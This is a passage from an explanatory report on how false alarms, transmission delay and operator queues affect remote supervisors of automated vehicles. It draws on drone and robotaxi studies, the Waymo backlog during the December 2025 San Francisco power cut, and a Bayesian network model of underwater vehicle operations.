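The rule is hard to apply to vehicles that rarely have problems, because "reliability" here means the share of all diagnoses that are correct, including those where the alarm stays silent. The system with a 95 per cent hit rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate is correct on 99 per cent of occasions, far above the 70 per cent line, although 91 per cent of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be correct on 99.9 per cent of occasions. A reliability figure of 99 per cent is therefore almost no help in predicting whether operators will believe an alarm. The share of alarms that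 are true, together with the hit rate, would be much more informative.

### Operators who keep responding

The best evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect comes from working air traffic controllers. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five centres. Of these alerts, 47 per cent were false. Yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there came too close to each other no more often.

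Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic themselves, so the alert was a backup, and doubting it did little harm. A supervisor who follows every vehicle continuously might be in the same position, but one with 30 vehicles relies on the alert to know where to look, so the finding is less reassuring for her. With only five centres, a relationship between false alerts and slow responses would also be hard to detect unless it was strong.

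*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that controllers using the West African system may begin to disregard reliable alarms if an unreliable one makes the same sound. A count of ignored alerts might not reveal this danger. Separate sounds would at least confine the distrust to the unreliable alarm.

Operators can sometimes check an alarm before deciding whether to believe or ignore it. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, published in 2014, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant where between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms were true. When few alarms were true and participants could not check them, they ignored a large share. They ignored far fewer when they could look up the underlying data, even if checking took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when they were given more to do at the same time. This agrees with the drone experiments,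 in which false alarms hurt detection only when pilots were busy.

In a meta-analysis of such studies, Schuler found that people check more often when a system performs badly and accept its alarms unchecked more often when a larger share are true. In his own experiments, participants also gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to gain time for a tracking task. Ignoring an alarm can thus be a reasonable decision when attention is more useful elsewhere. But an operator bases this decision on the alarms she has experienced, and the next one may concern a much more serious problem.

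A remote supervisor can check an alarm only against the data sent over the communication link. With a submerged vehicle, that may be just the next report from the same sensor. If that sensor is faulty, a second reading from it doesn't verify the alarm.

Performance also varies between operators, and for the same operator from hour to hour. In an experiment on supervising several drones, Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, measured participants' personality beforehand and their mood and stress around the time of the task. Personality didn't predict performance, but mood and stress did, and participants in high distress did worse when the task was demanding. Accuracy on the harder surveillance task fell over time, especially with unreliable automation, and participants relied less on the automation as the session went on. If this holds in control centres, managers would gain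 more from monitoring workload and shift length than from selecting operators by personality test.

### Alerts that kept people from intervening

Most of these experiments involved aircraft, and many are around 20 years old. Researchers have begun running similar tests with remote supervisors of automated cars, and in one of the first, the result was the opposite of what they expected.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor three to nine simulated cars at a time. Each car appeared as a video with a timer showing how long it had been stationary and a text message giving the reason. Participants had to identify cars that were stuck and pass them to another operator. The video's border turned amber once a car had been stationary for 10 seconds. In the final event for one car in each 15-minute trial, the researchers left out the amber signal, expecting people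 to overlook cars that needed help.

People intervened more often without the amber signal, whether or not the car needed help. The signal had therefore prevented some useful interventions as well as unnecessary ones. Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a general urge to act, which the signal reduces by suggesting that the car is aware of its situation.

A simpler explanation is that participants may have intervened because the status signal contradicted what they saw. According to the instructions, amber meant that the car had stopped, but probably only temporarily, so the "alert" was mildly reassuring. Green meant that the car was not stationary. If the border stayed green while the video and timer showed a stopped car, as the design implies, participants had a sensible reason to intervene. The missing signal also always came in a car's last event of the trial, so its effect is hard to separate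 from any change in behaviour as the trial went on.

The text messages influenced participants more than the colours did. Participants helped 92 per cent of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. They were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stopped, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants could not see whether the passengers were making progress, and some suggested a camera inside the car or further messages. An update after 30 seconds might therefore prevent needless interventions more easily than a better alarm would.

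Contradictory information has a similar effect on supervisors of ground vehicles. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people videos of an uncrewed ground vehicle with a scout drone flying ahead. In half the cases, the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's own sensors. Conflict made people more likely to take over but didn't make them take significantly longer to decide. They continued to value the drone's view despite the conflicts.

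In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026), supervisors watched an autonomous drone and could order an emergency landing. Stronger disturbances made them more likely to order one but hardly changed their reaction times. The older drone experiments had found large delays after false alarms. The results may differ because people in the older experiments had to break off another task to respond, while these supervisors were already watching the drone. Reaction time alone would be a poor measure of harm in such a job, because a supervisor can make a needless takeover as quickly as a necessary one.

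### A false "all is well"

A status message that wrongly reports that all is well has the same effect as a missed alarm. It may do more harm than no message, because without it the operator would have asked about the vehicle's condition. If a vehicle reports that its leaking battery compartment is dry, she has no reason to look further.

False alarms and false all-clears affect the operator differently. A false alarm takes up her time, and repeated false alarms make her less likely to comply with later ones. A false all-clear has no effect on her until the problem becomes obvious, when she may have little time left to respond. After that, she will probably rely less on the vehicle's silence and spend more time checking healthy systems. A single rate of erroneous messages doesn't capture this difference. Two fleets could each have 1 wrong message in 1,000, but if the errors were all false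 alarms in one fleet and all false all-clears in the other, their operators would have very different problems.

In the study by Dixon and colleagues, students used an aid that missed 80 per cent of failures. They knew that its silence was weak evidence that nothing had failed, and they accepted that silence on only 5 per cent of the failures it missed. An operator whose vehicle has reported correctly for months has no such reason to doubt it. Bogg and Birrell's participants left a car alone in 94 per cent of the cases in which it didn't ask for help, which suggests that she would usually accept a false all-clear.

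Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car send a confirming message when it is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain. An advantage they don't discuss is that a lost message leads the operator to check a healthy car, which is less harmful than overlooking a stuck one. But she has to notice that a message is missing, which is difficult with many vehicles on the screen, and the scheme doesn't help when a car wrongly confirms that it is performing as expected.

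### Setting the threshold

In theory, the best threshold depends on the cost of each error. Suppose a needless check costs F and a missed problem costs M. An alarm is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a problem is greater than

F / (F + M).

If missing a real problem is 1,000 times as bad as making a needless check, the alarm should sound even when the probability of a real problem is only 0.1 per cent. Designers therefore usually choose low thresholds and accept many false alarms.

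The formula assumes that the operator responds to every alarm, however many are false. In the earlier table, 45 per cent of alarms are true at the stricter threshold and 9 per cent at the lower one. Suppose, for illustration, that operators respond in time to 95 per cent of alarms at the stricter threshold but only 70 per cent at the lower one. The system then detects 81 problems at the stricter threshold, and the operators deal with 77 of them. At the lower threshold it detects 95, and they deal with 67. The lower threshold would be the better choice only if operators responded in time to more than 81 per cent of its alarms.

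Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots did better when an alert had a lower threshold. In two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, the pilots did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The alert produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses in the first experiment, and four times as many false alarms as misses in the second. Pilots in the second experiment detected conflicts much better (d′ was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first) and had less tracking error (245, compared with 274). They responded somewhat more slowly under certain conditions, but the delay may have helped, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer.

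The alert counts largely resolve the apparent contradiction between this result and the studies in which false alarms did more damage than misses. In the version with a simple on-off alert, the share of alarms that were false rose only from 22 to 28 per cent, while the share of conflicts that the system missed fell from 22 to 9 per cent. By contrast, in the example with 1 problem in 1,000, increasing the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent raises the share of alarms that are false from 55 to 91 per cent. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems in which most alarms are false, and they couldn't fully explain why detection improved so much. They also compared two separate groups of pilots, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the improvement.

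A threshold also determines when the alarm sounds. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones's study of collision warnings for drivers, describes the trade-off. An earlier warning gives the driver more time and a better chance of avoiding the hazard, but it is more likely to prove unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the danger passes by itself. Frequent unnecessary warnings reduce trust. A designer can't judge the threshold from error rates alone, because even an alarm that is always true is useless if it sounds too late for the operator to act.

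### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how likely a problem is. It might show red for a likely problem and amber for a possible one, so that operators can respond quickly to red without investigating every doubtful reading.

The earlier table shows how much this could help when problems are rare. If the system showed red above the threshold with a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate, and amber between that and the threshold with a 1 per cent rate, then over 100,000 occasions it would give 181 red alarms, of which 45 per cent are true, and 913 amber ones, of which 1.5 per cent are true. An ordinary alarm at the lower threshold would give the same 1,094 alarms without distinguishing between them. But an operator who learned to ignore amber alarms would miss the 14 real problems among them.

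Experiments give mixed evidence on whether graded alarms help. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alarms improved responses to the alarms when a simultaneous tracking task was difficult, but didn't improve the tracking. They also cite work by St. John and Manes in which graded information made a visual search more accurate, but participants had no second task. In Wickens and Colcombe's own two experiments, a three-level alert brought no general benefit. In the first, pilots had higher tracking error with the three-level alert than with a two-level one (282 against 265), and they also responded more slowly to conflicts with it when the tracking was difficult.

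Those experiments gave graded alerts little chance to help. In the first, 81 per cent of the highest-level alerts were true, compared with 78 per cent of ordinary alerts. In the second, the figures were 71 and 72 per cent. The top level was about as reliable as an ordinary alert, and the middle level was right about half the time, so pilots had an extra category to interpret and almost nothing to gain from it. A fair test for remote supervision would need a top level that is clearly more reliable than the rest. It would also need problems to be rare, so sessions would have to be long to collect enough of them.

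A cheaper measure is to tell operators in advance how often each kind of alarm is true. In Schuler's experiments, participants who were told these rates adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn them from experience. The advantage was small because everyone also got feedback after each trial. Remote supervisors may never find out whether an alarm they dismissed was true, so they could benefit more, if someone keeps the figures up to date as the software and the fleet change.

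## How do delay and false alarms make each other worse?

A slow link and a poor alarm system can together make an operator act too late, even if either would be tolerable alone. Suppose a ferry's operator has 5 seconds to spare. She could still act in time if the link were 3 seconds slower, or if she hesitated for 3 seconds because most of the alarms she hears are false. If both happen, she loses 6 seconds and acts a second too late.

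In that example, the two losses add up against a fixed deadline. But delay and false alarms can also make each other worse. With delay, a message that was true when sent may be false when it arrives, and doubtful alarms are harder to check. Needless alarms keep operators busy, which lengthens the wait for an answer.

### Messages that become false on the way

If a robotaxi correctly reports that a van is blocking its lane, but the van drives off before an agent opens the request, the agent sees a false alarm.

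The earlier formula for a scene that changes at random, 1 − e^(−t/20), also works for messages. In that case, t is the message's age, and the average duration of the reported condition replaces the 20 seconds. The durations below are invented.

| Message | Average duration of the condition | Age when read | Probability that it is no longer true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Van blocking lane", read at once | 30 s | 0.2 s | 0.7% |
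| "Van blocking lane", read after a wait | 30 s | 60 s | 86% |
| "Strong current", underwater vehicle | 10 min | 40 s | 6.4% |
| "Thruster healthy", underwater vehicle | 1,000 h | 40 s | 0.001% |

On the road, hardly any messages go out of date during transmission alone, but most messages about short-lived obstacles go out of date during a minute's wait for a free agent. Delay also produces many more false alarms than false all-clears, because a blocked lane soon clears, while a healthy thruster usually stays healthy for a long time.

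The third row shows how misleading an error rate measured on the vehicle can be. If the vehicle's sensors wrongly report a strong current in 1 message in 1,000, delay makes about 64 times as many messages false as the sensor errors do. An engineer testing the sensors would find none of the errors caused by delay, because each message was correct when the vehicle sent it. The operator may not be able to tell these errors from sensor faults, in which case she will trust the next alarm less, just as she would after a sensor fault.

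The vehicle can send a second message when the condition ends, but that message has to cross the same link. If the delay is constant, the alarm appears and clears equally late, so it stays on the supervisor's screen for as long as the condition lasted. If the second message is lost, the alarm stays there until somebody checks it.

### When checking takes too long

An operator with a fast link can tolerate a fairly bad alarm system because she can check every alarm. Suppose she hears 20 alarms an hour, of which two are true, and needs 10 seconds of live video to check each one. Checking them all takes less than 6 per cent of her time.

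Now suppose the alarms come from submerged vehicles, and to check each one the supervisor must request a new reading, with a delay of 40 seconds each way. If she can do other work while she waits, the checks take little more of her attention than before. But if she has to keep each case open, a check takes 90 seconds, and the 20 checks take up half of every hour.

The supervisor may not have time to check whether an alarm is true. Suppose a hazard leaves 120 seconds to respond, the alarm takes 40 seconds to reach her, and her command takes another 40 to get back. She has 40 seconds left for a check that takes at least 80, so she has to act on the alarm or ignore it without checking. If one alarm in ten is true, aborting every time wastes nine missions for each real problem, and ignoring every alarm risks losing a vehicle. With a fast link, she could check the same alarms before acting and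 avoid both.

In the chemical-plant experiments that Schuler describes, people ignored far more alarms when they couldn't check them. A slow link may therefore reduce compliance even if the same share of alarms is true. Sounding alarms earlier would recover some of the lost time, but more of them would be needless.

### One operator and a queue

A needless request also delays genuine ones by occupying the person who has to answer them. Suppose one operator takes requests in the order they arrive and spends 60 seconds on each, on average. If 12 genuine requests arrive per hour, she is busy for a fifth of the time. The standard formula for a simple queue is

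average wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share),

which gives 60 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 15 seconds before she starts on a request. With 24 needless requests an hour as well, she is busy for three-fifths of the time, and the average wait is 60 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 90 seconds. There are three times as many requests, but a genuine one waits six times as long.

| Needless requests per hour | Operator busy | Average wait | Genuine requests that wait over a minute |
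|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15 s | 9% |
| 12 | 40% | 40 s | 22% |
| 24 | 60% | 90 s | 40% |
| 36 | 80% | 240 s | 65% |
| 42 | 90% | 540 s | 81% |

The operator in the last row still has six free minutes in every hour, so a manager who looked only at her workload might think she could cope.

Transmission delay lengthens the handling time in the formula. Suppose each request takes two exchanges with the vehicle, each with a round trip of 3 seconds, and the operator can't turn to another case in between. Her handling time rises from 60 to 66 seconds. This adds about 4 seconds to the average wait when all requests are genuine, raising it from 15 to 19 seconds, but adds 38 seconds when there are also 24 needless requests an hour, raising it from 90 to 128.

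These figures assume that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that handling times vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones. If every case took exactly 60 seconds, the waits of 15 and 90 seconds would halve. The assumption that needless requests take as long to handle, on average, as genuine ones matters more. If the operator could dismiss the 24 needless requests in an average of 15 seconds each, genuine requests would wait 19 seconds instead of 90. Making needless requests easy to recognise can therefore help almost as much as preventing them.

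### Shared queues and withdrawn requests

Requests wait much less when several operators share a queue than when one works alone, because a request waits only if all the operators are busy. If three operators share three times as many requests, each is still busy 60 per cent of the time, but the average wait falls from 90 seconds to 18. With ten operators and 360 requests an hour, it is under 2 seconds. The benefit shrinks if only some operators have the right certificate for a request, as at Waymo, because fewer operators can then answer each kind of request.

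A large pool of operators does little to prevent long waits when many vehicles need help at once for the same reason. Ten operators who take a minute per request can answer 600 an hour. If 900 an hour arrive for half an hour, 150 requests are still waiting at the end, and the last of them waits 15 minutes. Even if the rate then returns to 360 an hour, the operators need almost 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

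Operators have less work if cars withdraw requests after resolving the problem themselves, as McNamara says most of Waymo's do. Suppose that, in the one-operator example, each needless request resolves itself after 10 seconds on average and then disappears, even if the operator has already opened it. Genuine requests would wait less than 17 seconds on average, barely longer than with no needless requests. Waiting would also filter out needless requests, so one still open after a minute would probably be genuine. If resolved requests stayed in the queue, operators would have to open each one to find out that the problem had gone.

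So a high number of needless requests is not in itself evidence of long waits at Waymo. McNamara adds that the company tracks requests by city, time of day and expected trips to make sure it has enough staff. That should work for predictable demand, such as on a Friday evening, but a forecast based on ordinary days can't predict a sudden event that makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

### Waiting for an operator who hasn't noticed

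A vehicle may also wait because nobody has realised that it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) divides a vehicle's waiting time into three parts: interaction time, when the operator is working on that vehicle's problem; queueing time, when she is busy with another vehicle; and time due to lost situation awareness, when she hasn't noticed the problem.

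Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Each person had one of four levels of computer assistance and completed two 30-minute sessions, one requiring 7 changes of plan and the other 13. Interaction time averaged 81.5 seconds, waiting due to queueing 35.0 seconds, and waiting due to lost situation awareness 263.7 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell don't specify whether these averages are per occasion or per session, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more informative than the seconds. Lost situation awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

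That share may be too high, because the researchers counted awareness as lost whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing. This would include an operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it.

Cummings and Mitchell then recalculated how many vehicles one person can supervise. The older formula divides the time a vehicle can be left alone by the time the operator needs to deal with it, and adds one. They added the other two waits to the second figure:

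vehicles = time left alone / (interaction + queueing + lost awareness) + 1.

If a vehicle can be left alone for 300 seconds and needs 60 seconds of interaction, the older formula gives a maximum of six vehicles. Adding 60 seconds of waiting reduces that maximum to 3.5. In the harder session, including waiting time reduced the predicted maximum by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the type of assistance. The reduction was smallest with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

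Another version highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested changes to the schedule. In the harder session, drones waited significantly longer with this version than with the most automated one, both in the queue and because operators lost awareness of the situation. Participants had become fixated on the predicted bottlenecks. The warnings had the same effect as false alarms, even though they weren't necessarily false, because drones that already had a problem waited while the operator worked on problems that might arise later. Only three people used each version, so this result is tentative.

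When a vehicle asks for help, it is noticed sooner but adds to the queue. In this experiment, vehicles spent over seven times as long unnoticed as they did queueing. If that ratio is typical, more alerts would at first save more time than they add. The benefit shrinks as the operator gets busier, because each extra request then adds more to the queue than the last.

### Does a busy operator also notice later?

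The queue formula assumes that an operator works at the same pace however busy she is. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) tested a related assumption with 74 people, who each supervised five simulated air and underwater vehicles online for ten minutes. In all three mixes of vehicles, people took longer to react to a new danger area across a vehicle's path in periods when they were busy 80 to 90 per cent of the time than in periods when they were busy 60 to 70 per cent. They also found fewer targets in the busiest periods.

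Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) appear to report the same experiment in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*. They added the relation between workload and waiting to a computer simulation of the operator's queue. The simulation then reproduced the observed results more accurately and made better predictions for other mixes of vehicles.

This suggests that the waits in the last two rows of the queue table are too short if the operator also has to notice some problems for herself. With 24 needless requests an hour, her workload would be below the level at which Nehme found slower reactions, and with 36 it would be at the edge of that level. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly when people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. She would reach 70 per cent with 30 needless requests an hour. However, Nehme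 observed how busy people were but didn't control it, so the busiest periods may also have been harder in other ways. At low workloads, he found slower reactions than at medium workloads with one mix of vehicles, and faster reactions with another.

Nehme also used data from one mix of vehicles to predict results for another. His simulation got the average wait for a search task right, but only because two errors cancelled out. The model used about 24 seconds per search when people took nearly 28, and it did not match the order in which they did their tasks. In his tests, an error in handling time distorted the predicted waits more than an equal error in how often requests arrived. Anyone who uses such a model for a control centre should therefore measure handling times over the real link, including its delay.

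The model in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) has the same practical consequence. Each additional vehicle an operator is given contributes less to the mission than the one before, and eventually adding another reduces what the operator achieves overall.

The drone experiment and Nehme's experiment both show that vehicles wait when operators are busy or inattentive. Neither experiment varied transmission delay or the reliability of alarms, and the 38 seconds in the queue example is still only a calculated figure.

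### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Three days later, Waymo explained what had happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but a car may first ask a remote agent for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that Saturday. So many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and in some cases the late answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, told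 the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The company thus confirms that dark traffic lights led to requests, the requests to a backlog, and the backlog to late answers. It does not say how many requests there were, how long the cars waited for answers, or how many cars stopped because of the delays. It also does not say whether the power cut slowed the mobile network, which would have delayed the requests in transit as well.

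The 7,000 crossings alone don't explain the backlog. Even if every one had produced a request that took an agent a full minute, they would have kept only about 19 agents busy over six hours. Waymo reported about 70 on duty worldwide two months later, though the number in December may have been different. If the same requests had come within two hours, they would have needed about 58 agents, while the company still had other cities to serve. The requests must therefore have been much more concentrated than the daily total suggests, or have taken much longer than usual, or have gone to only part of the staff. Stuck cars may also have sent repeated requests, which a count of successful crossings would not include.

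The stopped cars probably made the backlog harder to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. An agent who answers requests one by one can give a car good advice that it can't follow because the car in front is still waiting for an answer. The simple queue formula doesn't account for this because it treats every request as independent.

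Whether these requests were false alarms depends on what the agent was supposed to add. The cars correctly detected that the lights were dark, but their software already had a rule for dark lights, so a request was needless if the agent only confirmed that rule. Waymo evidently thinks many were needless, because it describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment and has changed the software so that cars proceed more decisively in a power cut. It has not published how often the agents' answers differed from the software's.

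Some requests were probably genuine from the start. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car that followed the four-way-stop rule could have driven against an officer's signals. An agent who looked at the picture might have prevented that, but the request would have had to wait among the routine ones. Other requests may have become genuine because of the wait, since a car that stops in a junction to send an unnecessary request does need attention once it is blocking traffic.

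Waymo's remedy is to send the whole fleet information about the power cut, so that each car has less need to query an agent about each dark traffic light. This addresses the shared cause of the surge in queries, which hiring more agents would not. The remaining risk is at junctions with police officers, where a car that sends fewer queries has to recognise without an agent's help that the usual rule doesn't apply.

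## How does a Bayesian network put numbers on delay and false alarms?

Thieme and Utne designed their 2017 risk model for people who design underwater vehicles or plan their missions. Most earlier risk analyses of these vehicles dealt with technical faults. Their model links 24 factors, including transmission delay and the erroneous message rate, to calculate the probability that the operators and the vehicle will work together adequately.

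"Adequate" collaboration is not the same as a successful mission. The model is meant to be part of a larger one that would also cover the sea and weather, technical failures, and outside requirements such as regulations. Inadequate collaboration makes a failed mission or a lost vehicle more likely, but the model does not calculate by how much.

### What a Bayesian network does

In a Bayesian network, such as the one from the ferry experiment, arrows connect the factors, pointing from cause to effect. Each factor has a few possible states. Factors with no arrows leading to them are inputs, and the analyst supplies the probabilities of their states. Every other factor has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states.

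Suppose a network had only two factors, with an arrow from delay to the operator's reaction time. The table below uses Thieme and Utne's numbers for a strong influence.

| | Long reaction time | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Medium delay | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Short delay | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

If the probabilities of a long, medium and short delay are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, the probability of a long reaction time is

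0.01 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0225.

The network can also be used to calculate the probability of a cause from its effect. If an operator reacted slowly, the probability that the delay was long is 0.009 / 0.0225, or 40 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before the slow reaction was known. In the full model, software does the same kind of calculation for all 24 factors.

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, although real influences often do. An operator who distrusts a vehicle checks it more often, which adds to her workload, and a high workload can make her rely on the vehicle too much. Where two factors affected each other, Thieme and Utne kept only the direction that the research literature mentioned more often.

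### The paths through the network

Transmission delay has arrows to reaction time and to the operators' situation awareness. The erroneous message rate has a single arrow, to a factor called feedback from the system. Feedback also depends on the design of the interface and on "etiquette", which here means whether the vehicle's messages are clear and avoid needless interruption. The two factors therefore reach the result by four paths:

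- delay → reaction time → operator performance → collaboration
- delay → situation awareness → operator performance → collaboration
- erroneous messages → feedback → situation awareness → operator performance → collaboration
- erroneous messages → feedback → trust → situation awareness → operator performance → collaboration

Collaboration also depends on how well the vehicle performs its autonomous functions. This performance depends on the reliability of those functions and on the vehicle's own situation awareness (its ability to sense its surroundings, interpret them and predict what will happen).

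In the network, workload depends only on the number of tasks, the number of vehicles and the level of autonomy. Neither delay nor erroneous messages has an arrow to workload, so the network leaves out the extra checking that false alarms cause and the extra time a slow link adds to each case.

The article is inconsistent about a few other arrows. In the text, Thieme and Utne say that trust and workload directly influence operator performance and that workload influences trust, but they list no weights for these arrows. The listed weights are enough to reproduce their main result, so the calculation apparently did not use the extra arrows.

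### What counts as a long delay or a high error rate

Most factors have three states, ordered from worst to best. These are the proposed limits for some of the inputs:

| Input | Worst | Intermediate | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission delay | over 40 s | 20 to 40 s | under 20 s |
| Erroneous message rate | over 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| Reliability of autonomous functions | 95% or less | over 95%, up to 99% | over 99% |
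| Operators' experience | under 6 months | 6 to 12 months | over a year |
| Mission duration | over 8 hours | 4 to 8 hours | under 4 hours |

The delay limits apply to one-way delay. Reaction time, feedback and situation awareness have no numerical limits; reaction time, for example, can only be long, medium or short.

The analyst uses the seconds and error rates only to choose a state, not in the calculation itself, so a delay of 41 seconds has the same effect as a delay of an hour. It would be a mistake to adapt the network to ferries just by redefining a long delay as 2 seconds. The tables would stay the same, and several of the ratings behind them assume a slow underwater vehicle.

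### Filling the tables

Situation awareness has six causes with three states each, which gives 729 combinations. Each combination needs three probabilities, so this one table has 2,187 entries. Farr, Mengersen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Combining opinions for use in Bayesian Networks* that analysts often rely on experts for such numbers. However, no expert could sensibly estimate thousands of them one by one.

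Thieme and Utne simplified a method that Vinnem, Bye and colleagues developed for offshore oil and gas installations (*Risk modelling of maintenance work on major process equipment*, 2012). They rated each arrow as strong or weak instead of estimating each probability individually, relying on their own judgement with some support from the literature. Each rating has a template that gives the probabilities of the effect's worst, intermediate and best states.

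| State of the cause | Strong influence | Weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |
| Intermediate | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Best | 0.01 / 0.09 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 |

A strong influence has a weight of 3 and a weak one has a weight of 1. To fill in a table, the analyst takes the template row for each cause and averages the rows using these weights.

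Their worked example concerns the performance of the vehicle's autonomous functions. Reliability and the vehicle's situation awareness are both strong influences, so each has half of the total weight. If reliability is mediocre and the vehicle's awareness is low, the probability of low performance is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.025 + 0.45 = 0.475.

The 0.025 comes from mediocre reliability and the 0.45 from low awareness. The article swaps these two labels, but the total is correct. The same averaging gives 0.495 for medium performance and 0.03 for high performance.

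Averaging gives odd results when one cause points to low performance and another to high. With low reliability and high vehicle awareness, the table gives a 45.5 per cent chance of low performance, a 45.5 per cent chance of high performance and only a 9 per cent chance of anything in between. One might instead expect medium performance, or low performance if a vehicle needs both qualities to function.

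### How they rated delay and erroneous messages

The next table lists every rating on the four paths, with the share of the total weight that follows from it.

| Influence | Rating | Share of weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay on reaction time | Strong | 3/10 | Messages and commands travel slowly through water |
| Delay on situation awareness | Weak | 1/14 | Operators have no live video or direct control |
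| Erroneous messages on feedback | Weak | 1/7 | Marginal compared with how the system presents information |
| Feedback on situation awareness | Strong | 3/14 | Operators depend heavily on it |
| Feedback on trust | Strong | 3/10 | Presentation matters for building the right level of trust |
| Trust on situation awareness | Strong | 3/14 | Too much or too little trust is decisive |
| Reaction time on operator performance | Weak | 1/12 | The vehicles are slow and usually leave enough time |
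| Situation awareness on operator performance | Strong | 3/12 | Operators need it to know what to do |

Experience and training are the other strong influences on operator performance. Fatigue is a weak influence because a tired operator can still perform adequately and because few studies have examined its role in this work. Procedures are also a weak influence, on the grounds that they help less in critical situations than in normal operation.

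These ratings determine how much each factor can change the next. Compared with a short delay, a long delay raises the probability of a long reaction time by 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.01), or about 27 percentage points, and the probability of low situation awareness by (0.60 − 0.10) / 14, or 3.6 points. Compared with a low erroneous message rate, a high rate raises the probability of poor feedback by (0.60 − 0.10) / 7, or 7.1 points.

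Because the tables are weighted averages, these differences stay the same whatever state the other causes are in. For example, a long delay does the same harm whether many messages are wrong or nearly all are right. The network therefore only adds the effects of delay and false alarms, and cannot represent one making the other's effect worse.

The first rating in the table also implies that "reaction time" here combines transmission delay with human reaction time, because a slow acoustic link doesn't make a person think or move more slowly.

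The reason for the low rating of erroneous messages is open to question. It rests on research into etiquette, including an experiment in which 16 people diagnosed simulated engine faults with the help of an automated adviser. They did better when the adviser did not interrupt them, but they also did better when its advice was right 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, which suggests that errors are more than a marginal influence.

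That experiment also didn't test error rates near 1 in 1,000. The later paper *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) also compared reliabilities of 60 and 80 per cent. Errors may matter more when an aid is wrong that often than when 1 status message in 1,000 is wrong. The weak rating could therefore be right for a submerged vehicle, but the etiquette research doesn't establish that it is.

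### Trust that can be wrong in two directions

Trust needed its own rules because its best state, adequate trust, lies between distrust and overreliance. Thieme and Utne matched the states of its four causes to the states of trust as follows.

| Cause | Leads to distrust | Leads to adequate trust | Leads to overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from the system | Poor | Good | Mediocre |
| Operators' experience | Low | High | Medium |
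| Operators' training | Low | High | Adequate |
| Reliability of autonomous functions | Low | Mediocre | High |

They explain the first row by saying that an operator with mediocre feedback may overlook signs of trouble. The last row means that operators rely too much on a very reliable vehicle, so better reliability improves the vehicle's performance but slightly worsens the operator's.

Distrust and overreliance have the same effect on situation awareness because both use the template for the worst state. If fewer erroneous messages improve feedback from poor to mediocre, distrust changes to overreliance, and awareness does not improve through trust. That improvement requires good feedback. Thieme and Utne acknowledge that trust needs a more refined treatment, perhaps with its own templates.

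In the network, false alarms and false reports that all is well both raise the erroneous message rate, so either makes the same mixture of distrust and overreliance more likely. Drone pilots, however, reacted differently to false alarms and misses.

### Dividing the result between operator and vehicle

The final factor, collaboration, is either adequate or inadequate. Low performance by either the operator or the vehicle gives a 10 per cent probability of adequate collaboration. Medium performance gives 90 per cent and high performance 99 per cent, so going from low to medium changes the probability far more than going from medium to high.

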